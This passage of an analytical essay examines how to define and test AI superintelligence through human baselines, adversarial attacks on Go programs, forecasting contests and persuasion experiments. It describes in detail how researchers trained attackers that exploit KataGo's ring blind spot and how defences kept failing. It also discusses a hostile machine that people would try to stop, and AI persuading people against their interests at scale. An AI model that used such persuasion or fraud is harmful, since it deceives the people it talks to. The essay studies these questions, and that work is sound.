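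Many comparisons don't include enough detail for a reader to judge their fairness. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI that interprets images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) assumes a human score of 100 percent on household and office tasks because their designers chose tasks that people routinely do, though real people sometimes fail at them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developers should state the number of participants, their qualifications, their time limit and the resources they could use.

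Reporting the test conditions doesn't settle which ones are right. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same tools as the machine, but if both could search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test would measure how well they search. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used human scores from people who had eight hours for each research-engineering task and could use AI tools, and warns that this may have biased the scores upwards. That is a bias if the aim is to measure unaided people, but an employer deciding whether to replace its engineers would want to know how they perform with their usual tools.

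Morris and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. To decide whether one is safe enough, they would compare it with a person driving a car that has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. Superintelligence has no such obvious alternative, because the word is supposed to describe a level of ability rather than a decision about what to buy.

The result also depends on how the comparison treats money and time. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and one copy of a machine costs $2. If both sides get the same budget, rather than one worker each, the expert faces fifty copies instead of one. Chojecki's definition of superintelligence takes the equal-budget approach, putting machines and expert teams under the same price caps. The result then depends on wages and electricity prices, and a machine could become superintelligent because chips got cheaper. And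 if a machine takes one year to produce exactly what a research field produces in ten, it has outperformed the field only if the score counts speed.

These choices remain even without a human baseline. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* proposes measuring how quickly a system acquires new skills "under realistic resource constraints", but someone has to decide which constraints are realistic.

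### Better equipment or better intelligence

A sceptic might say that a machine that thinks as people do, but with faster hardware, more memory and many copies of itself, is better equipped than people without being more intelligent. A crane lifts more than a person, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, yet nobody thinks either has a superior mind.

Burnell and colleagues admit that if we assess a whole system, including its tools, the intelligence we attribute to a model depends on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They also leave speed off their list of faculties, because it depends on a system's hardware and network as well as on how well it thinks.

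We can test how much of a machine's lead comes from equipment by giving people an equivalent, such as more time. If a mathematician with a year matches a machine with an hour, the machine's advantage at that task is speed. Genewein and colleagues' baseline of 200,000 years of expert work similarly makes up for much of a machine's advantage in speed and numbers.

A million copies of a human-level AI, each running ten times as fast as a person, would do ten million years of thinking in a year, so they would still match the group's 200,000 years in about a week. If the work divided well among them, they could pass the test without any copy being smarter than an ordinary expert. Genewein and colleagues accept this and think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster human-level systems amounted to superintelligence.

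This seems a reasonable use of the word. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by how well a system predicts and steers, so a system that does both far better than a research field qualifies, whatever its method. The calculator doesn't qualify because it can do only arithmetic. A definition that reserves "superintelligence" for a new kind of thinking that people couldn't follow even with unlimited time describes a different concept.

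The objection is more useful as a prediction about which tasks equipment will help with. Genewein and colleagues discuss co-author Lerchner's hypothesis that AI trained on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. They imagine training a modern model on the same amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If the hypothesis is right, such systems might surpass people only through speed and memory, and would struggle wherever progress needs fundamentally new concepts.

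A system with that weakness would not meet the definition if it did worse than research fields at developing new theories, because those tasks count too. Genewein and colleagues think a large collective of AIs might still get past the barrier even if no single AI could, but they treat both this and the hypothesis itself as open questions. An examiner could find the weakness by testing the system on enough different tasks, without first settling whether its advantages come from equipment or intelligence.

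The objection does show that a model has no fixed place on the scale. The same model might outperform a research field when running as a million copies in a data centre, but lose to a good engineer when running as one copy on a laptop. To call it a superintelligence, we have to say how much computing power it gets, just as we have to say how many people it is compared with.

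## Go programs that beat champions and lose to weak opponents

Go has one agreed goal and a clear winner, so it should be one of the easier steering tasks for judging whether a machine has surpassed people. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure this lookahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

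By ordinary standards, KataGo is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that with 512 visits a move it would rate more than 600 Elo points above the best human player. A player with a 600-point lead should win about 97 games in 100. The estimate comes from a chain of comparisons with other programs, one of which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals.

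In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The handicap is better evidence of the gap between them than the result is. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Even so, most people in the Go world had expected him to lose the match, and he did lose the first game. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) adds that KataGo wasn't allowed to calculate during his turns.

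### Training an opponent for one program

KataGo trained against copies of itself. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights directly, and the attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

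The attacker started out playing at random and would have lost every game to KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time the attacker won often enough.

The researchers' first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without any lookahead. It won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass when ending the game meant losing under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of the rematch.

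A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, found a weakness in how KataGo judges positions. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

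KataGo lost 97 percent of 1,000 games to this attacker when using 4,096 visits a move, well beyond what it needs to beat any professional. With ten million visits a move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware, it lost 72 percent of 50 games. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find the right move in five positions from lost games where it could still have won, and it chose a losing move in all five.

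The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. After more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, it ranked at about a novice's level. So KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. This is a problem for the estimate of KataGo's strength, because chaining comparisons assumes that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one.

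Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* reports that he thought the trick wasn't "super-difficult" to learn and that a human opponent would have spotted it easily.

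Other Go programs share the weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it won 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. People who learned the method have since beaten both programs.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against a newer network and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. In one, they ran nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against KataGo. In the other, they built a Go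 program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, because KataGo's kind might focus too much on small areas of the board.

Newly trained attackers beat all three defences. The results in the first three rows of the table are from Wang and colleagues, and the rest are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program | Defence | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
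| KataGo, 2022 | None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo was getting better or worse. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the nine-round version of KataGo, beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. That version also lost very few games to the attacks it had practised against. It had learned to stop particular attacks without learning how to handle rings in general, though people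 find all the variants about equally easy to defend against.

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from capturing a stone back. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it won less often when KataGo searched more.

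These experiments don't show how vulnerable KataGo was by 2026, because the newest network in them dates from May 2024. Shin's match doesn't show this either, because he won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory.

Tseng and colleagues thought one promising approach was to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in another two-player game, programs trained this way were generally harder to exploit, but an attacker trained against each one eventually beat it more than half the time.

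### Average and worst-case performance

Wu told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". To make the distinction exact, let w(s) be a program's chance of winning against an opponent who uses strategy s, and let q(s) be the share of games in which opponents use it. Then

average performance = Σ q(s)w(s), and worst-case performance = the lowest w(s) for any s.

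A player's average win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose a program wins 99.9 percent of its games against ordinary opponents but only 5 percent against one special strategy. A human champion wins 90 percent against the same opponents and 99 percent against the special strategy, which is weak against anyone who anticipates it. If opponents use the strategy in a fraction q of games, the program wins 0.999 − 0.949q of its games on average and the champion wins 0.90 + 0.09q.

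| Games in which opponents use the strategy | Program wins | Champion wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 94.5% |
| All | 5.0% | 99.0% |

The program ranks higher if opponents use the strategy in fewer than about 9.5 percent of games. Above that, the champion ranks higher, although neither plays any differently. The champion's worst-case performance is always better, at 90 percent compared with the program's 5 percent.

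q can change quickly. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's explainer, notes that the ring positions rarely occur in human games but a simple strategy produces them reliably. So q was close to zero until the researchers published their method. Since then, anyone who has learned the method can use it in every game.

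Researchers still often mean average performance when they call a program superhuman. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word for a program that came first in ten weekly rankings of an online strategy game and had a winning record against each of the two strongest humans. These results are good evidence of how the program performs against the opponents it met, but not of how it would perform against one trained specifically to beat it.

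Worst-case performance depends on which opponents we include. Game theorists call a strategy exploitable if an opponent who knows it can gain by choosing the best possible reply. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures this gain exactly in small games, where it is zero only if neither player could do better by changing strategy. Nobody can calculate it for Go, and training an attacker gives only an upper limit on a program's worst-case win rate. KataGo's is at most about 28 percent at ten million visits, and a better attacker might push it lower.

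But human champions are exploitable too, since KataGo can beat them. If we include every possible opponent, KataGo and Shin both have a worst case close to zero, so we can't use worst-case performance to decide which of them is better. Using it as the standard would make "superhuman" mean "optimal", which Arbital's scale and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) both treat as a separate level.

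Tseng and colleagues use a more practical standard, calling a program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. KataGo fails this standard, which is close to relative efficiency in that both depend on whether people can foresee an error.

### What an isolated failure shows

One response is that a system people can reliably beat has not surpassed them. The LessWrong forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws this conclusion. It fits the ordinary meaning of "surpassed", since the point of Go is to win and Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. It also fits Arbital's scale, on which a superhuman player always wins.

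Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend the opposite reading. They discuss image-labeling programs, which can confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways people can't see. They think such a mistake on its own shows only a blind spot, because they reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity. If it were, a mistake no human would make might show that the program was nowhere near our level. Humans have blind spots too, and nobody concludes that we lack general intelligence because optical illusions fool us.

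They don't discuss Go, but their argument applies well to it. KataGo misjudges rings but is still skilled in other positions, and Shin still took a two-stone handicap to play it. The ring attacker also had an advantage that nobody has over a human champion, because it trained on about a million games, most of them against opponents that never adapted to it. If someone could play a million games against a copy of Shin that never learned from them, they might well find a trick that beats him.

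Being good at a game that people play repeatedly includes learning from defeats, and KataGo does this worse than a beginner. A novice can learn to defend against the ring from a short explanation, whereas KataGo practised on ring positions for more than a year and still lost to new versions of the trick.

It also matters how isolated the failure is. One suggestion in the discussion of the LessWrong post is that KataGo may have only a bug or two, which more training could remove. Another is that it has a huge number of misjudgements, so fixing one always leaves others for a new attacker to find. The later experiments fall between these two views, since most of the new attacks were variants of the ring but the two-stone gift was not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's defence covers failures on a single task or a small range of tasks, and it would weaken if more failures kept turning up.

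### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reading seems right if the goal is to measure how much KataGo understands about Go. But Yudkowsky and Soares want a definition that helps predict whether people could stop a hostile machine. People trying to stop it would look for its weaknesses, so its record against opponents who didn't could badly overstate its chances of winning. Optical illusions also matter more when someone uses them on purpose. For example, an army with excellent eyesight in general can still waste bombs on inflatable tanks.

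The word "almost" in their definition therefore leaves room for a weakness that people can exploit. If a machine outdoes people in 999 of every 1,000 situations and chance decides which one comes up, the exception hardly matters. But people who know about the exception and can bring it about, as Pelrine could with the ring, can win every time.

People have to find such an exception before they can exploit it. The Go researchers had a copy of KataGo, could play as many free games as they wanted, and used rules that didn't let it refuse to play. People facing a hostile superintelligence might have no copy and might not survive their first defeat. Access to a similar system could be enough, since Pelrine beat a program that the team had never trained against. But a machine could also study people for weaknesses, and there are far more records of human behaviour than of any one machine's.

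A definition meant for contests therefore has to specify how much each side knows about the other, how many attempts each gets, and whether it can learn between them. In 2022, KataGo was superhuman against anyone who played it without special preparation, but not against someone who had learned the ring trick.

A law that used only the stricter reading would have the same loophole as a ban modelled on Good's "all", because a developer could escape it by publishing one trick that beats its system. A system with an undiscovered weakness would also be misclassified, or its classification would change once someone found the weakness, as someone did with KataGo. If the aim is to warn of danger, it makes more sense to test a system against people who have had as much time and access to it as they could realistically expect before a real conflict.

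## Forecasting and persuasion: contests between AI systems and people

KataGo's record shows that a machine can far surpass people at a game. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think games are a misleading guide to how far AI could surpass people at other tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and make two predictions that contests could test. The first is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if they work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

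Forecasting an election is prediction and persuading someone is steering, so the two tasks cover both halves of Yudkowsky and Soares's definition.

### Why people might already be near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines beat people by a wide margin at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, and that speed is much less important in most real work. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting is "irreducible" because the events themselves are partly random. If an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster's squared error averages 0.16. If the best people average 0.17 on such events, no machine can improve on them by more than 0.01.

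A machine that clearly beat teams of trained forecasters on geopolitical questions would refute the first prediction, but the word "meaningfully" makes it hard to say how clear the win must be. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. The allowance could matter a great deal. A probability that is off by d adds d² to a forecaster's expected squared error, so always being seven percentage points too cautious adds only about 0.005. A machine's lead of that size might come from avoiding a habit that people could correct themselves.

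They also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. A contest could hardly refute this, since people can copy the answers of an AI that forecasts better than they do. But if they only copy, their success shows only how good the AI is. The prediction about forecasting is easier to test because it involves only simple tools.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which software generates from data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflicts. The other half are "market" questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on events or submit probabilities.

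In October 2025, the best AI model in the Forecasting Research Institute's sample had an average squared error of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By January 2026, the superforecasters' lead was 0.017, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

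In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. This is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. On dataset questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment because they often concern one-off events.

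Market scores take some unpacking. ForecastBench converts squared error into an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(average squared error)).

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 50. The superforecasters and the newer AI systems answered different questions, so the index also has to adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reconstructs how it does so. On the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions, their average squared error was 0.0830, which was 0.0173 lower than the 0.1003 error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Subtracting that lead from the market's average error on the whole pool of questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6.

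These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Copying the market price shown with the question | 70.9 |
| The institute's own AI set-ups, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same set-ups, not shown the price | 51.5 |

Cassi's one-point lead equals about 0.005 in squared error, roughly what the habit of being seven percentage points too cautious adds. The index is also unsuitable for tracking progress. Between April and August the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the questions had become harder, even though their forecasts hadn't changed.

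The 39 superforecasters answered the questions only once, in July 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that they worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. It cites randomised trials in which teams forecast better than individuals, which matters because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about teams. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and planned to collect new ones in the fall of 2026.

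### Copying the market

Everyone who answers a market question on ForecastBench's main leaderboard can use a market price, as the superforecasters could. That price already combines many people's opinions, so a high score may show only that a forecaster repeated it. Without the price, the institute's own set-ups did little better than answering 50 percent every time. With it, they improved by about 16 points but still did worse than if they had simply copied it. Good Judgment points to an earlier model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

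Cassi's system does more than copy market prices, since it scores well above the price shown with the questions. But Bastani and colleagues describe a step in which the system compares its forecast with the market's and reconsiders if they differ a lot. In an earlier version, this step reduced the system's squared error by nearly 0.01, about twice its later lead over the superforecasters.

A system that predicts well by consulting markets still predicts well, but its scores are a poor guide to how it would answer questions that have no market. For example, a company that wants to know whether its own supplier will miss a deadline can't look up a price.

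When hundreds of entries compete, one can also easily look impressive by chance. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the due date and, after correcting for the number of comparisons, found that 442 were reliably worse than the market and none was reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Tested on their own, both beat the market by more than chance would usually produce. Dominus thinks it fair to test them that way because other people had singled them out beforehand. That seems reasonable, although Cassi's system had attracted attention because it was near the top of a long list.

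### Professionals against a team of bots

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which ten professionals and a team of ten bots answered 99 shared questions. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company would file to go public by a certain date. Others required a number, such as the average American petrol price in April, or a choice among several options.

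Metaculus picked the bot team by its results on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't earn a bot its place. It then combined each team's answers, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The bot team's score on each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

Numeric questions use probability densities instead. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table's last column converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would typically have assigned to an outcome the professionals put at 50 percent.

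| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus released on December 1. The remaining gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

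The spring contest also ruled out a large gap in either direction, which is stronger evidence of near-equality than a high p-value alone. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots probably assigned the actual outcomes probabilities between 5 percent lower and 2 percent higher, in relative terms, than the professionals did.

In the spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger, so the two teams were almost level on average. Whether the professionals won therefore depends on whether we treat each question as a separate task or compare averages.

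The result also depends on the mix of questions. The bots averaged −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and +3.47 on numeric ones. If a contest had only these two types and the averages stayed the same, the bots would have won whenever more than 42 percent of the questions were numeric. Metaculus warns that the samples for each type are small, so the exact figure means little. But in a close contest, the organisers can change the winner by changing the mix, even if they don't intend to favour either side.

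The professionals also had more time. They had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had 90 minutes. If both sides had 90 minutes, the bots would probably be ahead. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company called Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system answered one question by reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speed rarely matters. Forecasting an election doesn't require fast reactions, but a forecaster who works quickly enough to check every relevant document has less need to guess.

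De Neufville also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information, so the human baseline in these contests is rising too.

### Why combining forecasts helps

The leading AI entries are often combinations. xAI's system in late 2025 averaged eight of its own forecasts, and Cassi's uses several models. Averaging helps whenever forecasts differ, because

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

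Suppose a market gives two events chances of 90 and 50 percent, and an AI gives them 40 and 10 percent. The first event happens and the second doesn't. The market's squared errors add up to 0.26 and the AI's to 0.37. Averaging the two sets of forecasts gives 65 and 30 percent, with a total error of 0.21. The AI is the worse forecaster, but its mistakes are different enough to correct some of the market's.

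*AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result on a larger scale, for a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. On a set of questions from prediction markets, the system did worse than the market consensus, but a blend of the two did better than the consensus alone. A contest that ranked only the separate entries would have put the AI below the market without measuring what it added to the combined forecast.

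The formula guarantees that an average beats the average member, but not the best one, so adding weak forecasters can make a team worse. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, against −0.26 for the ten-bot team. The ten-bot team's score hardly measures a single mind, because the bots came from several makers and outsiders chose them and combined their answers. Genewein and colleagues would still accept a collective as a superintelligence if it were good enough.

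### Has the forecasting prediction failed?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". The forecasting prediction may soon be falsified, but saying it already has been goes too far. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and the contests show AI matching people. The contests also don't test geopolitical forecasting separately, since their questions include aircraft deliveries, sport and the weather.

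Narayanan and Kapoor use elections as an example, and one recent comparison suggests that skilled people can still improve election forecasts. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average squared error of 0.086 for superforecasters over 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but a Republican win would have widened the gap. One correct judgment, that Democrats would do well nationally, could explain most of the superforecasters' lead. They were more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and their advantage in those three states equals nearly three quarters of their overall lead. Because the comparison was with a market, it doesn't show how the superforecasters would have done against the best AI.

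We should also expect a draw if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are close to the limit. AI would improve until it reached the same limit, then stop. But a system that was going to overtake people would first have to draw level with them, so parity in 2026 fits both views. Results from the next few years will be better evidence, provided the questions stay comparable. If AI scores flatten at the human level while the systems keep improving at other work, that will suggest the limit is real.

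There is already some evidence that the limit of forecasting accuracy is above the level of today's markets. If superforecasters or a blend with AI can beat market prices, then those prices didn't reflect all the available information.

AI's success at traditional forecasting may not carry over to other kinds of questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) believes that AI now equals or beats top people at traditional forecasting, but reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still expect superforecasters to do better on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. Decision makers usually want to know whether electing Democrats would cause a crash, which is an even harder question. A correct conditional forecast could mislead them, because an economy that is already failing might both help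 the Democrats win and lead to a crash.

People and machines can also make the same mistake. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. A single surprise can't show that 5 percent was unreasonable, but Alexander describes a pattern of underestimating AI progress. Forecasters who share a bias can tie in a contest even when they could all do much better.

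### Persuading someone to pay a price

Persuasion is harder than forecasting to turn into a contest. Forecasters answer the same question and are judged by the same event, but the result of an attempt at persuasion depends on who the target is, what they stand to lose and how long the persuader has.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that people often overlook the part of their prediction about self-interest. Their example is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which measured how well language models could persuade people. In some tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. In others, agreeing had a small cost, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people often give to charity anyway, so these tests don't necessarily show whether AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. They add that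 the paper acknowledges how far its tests were from real life.

Suppose a chatbot recommends an investment fund, and a listener raises their rating of it from five out of ten to seven. The listener may have been convinced, or may just be agreeing out of politeness, since a rating commits them to nothing. Getting them to move their savings is much harder, because their doubts may return overnight, a friend may call the fund a fraud, and the bank may ask questions. A method might slightly raise many people's ratings without getting anyone to move money. Another might fail with almost everyone but still get a few people to hand over everything they have.

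A contest in changing opinions can rank persuaders differently from a contest in getting people to act. A good experiment on action would randomly assign people to a skilled human persuader, an AI or no persuader, record what they did, and check again some weeks later. The group with no persuader would show how many people would have acted anyway.

Costly acts are also rarer than changes of opinion, so the experiment has to be larger. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

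7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If human persuaders succeed with 1 percent of their targets and the AI with 2 percent, that is about 2,300 people in each group. Detecting a five-point difference in opinion on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25 points, takes only about 400. Ethics sets a limit too, since researchers can't try to ruin their participants. They can test small losses, but someone who can be talked out of £20 can't necessarily be talked out of a house.

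It makes more sense to judge whether people act "against their own self-interest" by the actual consequences than by what they expect to happen. The victim of an investment fraud thinks the payment will make them rich, so if the phrase covered only acts that people know will hurt them, it would exclude most successful fraud. Under the broader reading, deception counts as a way of steering.

The allowance that Narayanan and Kapoor consider making for people's limited patience is also bigger than it looks, because patience is much of the skill in some frauds. These frauds depend on months of friendly messages, and a machine that can keep sending them may succeed where a cleverer person gives up.

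The number of conversations matters for the same reason. A person who holds 20 conversations a day would need about 137 years to hold a million. An AI that was no more persuasive than that person in any one conversation, but could hold the million at once, would steer far more people. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about skill in a single conversation even if the AI was vastly superhuman at swaying a population. A definition that counts "almost every steering problem" has to include both tasks.

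### What a win or a draw can establish

A contest supports conclusions only about the kinds of questions or people it sampled. If a bot team convincingly beat the professionals on several hundred new Metaculus questions, we could expect it to win on similar questions, but we couldn't infer that it would be better at causal questions, ten-year forecasts or questions that a company keeps private. Likewise, if an AI persuaded more strangers online to give up £20 than human persuaders did, we couldn't infer that it would be better at persuading a minister than a diplomat who has known the minister for years.

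A convincing win also puts a lower bound on headroom. Let H be the best human performance on a task, A the AI's performance and O the best possible, each as an expected score where higher is better. Since the best possible performance is at least as good as the AI's,

O − H ≥ A − H.

If the best human persuaders succeed with 4 percent of a group and an AI succeeds with 6 percent, the best possible persuader would beat those people by at least two percentage points, and perhaps by far more. If the AI draws or loses, the contest doesn't show whether a better persuader is possible. For the same reason, forecasting contests can't confirm that people are near the limit, however many draws they produce.

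To put an upper bound on how much forecasters could improve, we need to know how well anyone could do. We see only one outcome of each real election, but Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times to see how often each outcome follows from the same position. If one side wins 700 of 1,000 replays, its chance of winning is close to 70 percent under those conditions of play, and no forecaster who sees only the saved position can expect to do better than by giving that probability. Researchers could then measure how far people and AI fall short of that forecast, at least within the game.

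## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence: an average over all computable tasks

The winner of a forecasting contest can depend on which questions its organisers choose. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to avoid such choices in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over every task a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler tasks.

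### Environments, rewards and weights

An environment is anything that an agent can act on and that sends back observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, watches them land, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up 64 percent of the time, and a player who notices the bias will switch to guessing two.

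The reward is a number that tells the agent how good its situation is. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, so changing what earns a reward changes the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the goal as a free parameter of steering, while Legg and Hutter include every goal that a computer could score, each as part of a different environment.

This puts prediction and steering on one scale, because both are scored in units of reward. An environment can test prediction by rewarding each correctly predicted digit, or test steering by rewarding arrival at a shop. How much a gain in prediction counts relative to a gain in steering then depends on how much reward each environment gives and how much weight it has in the average.

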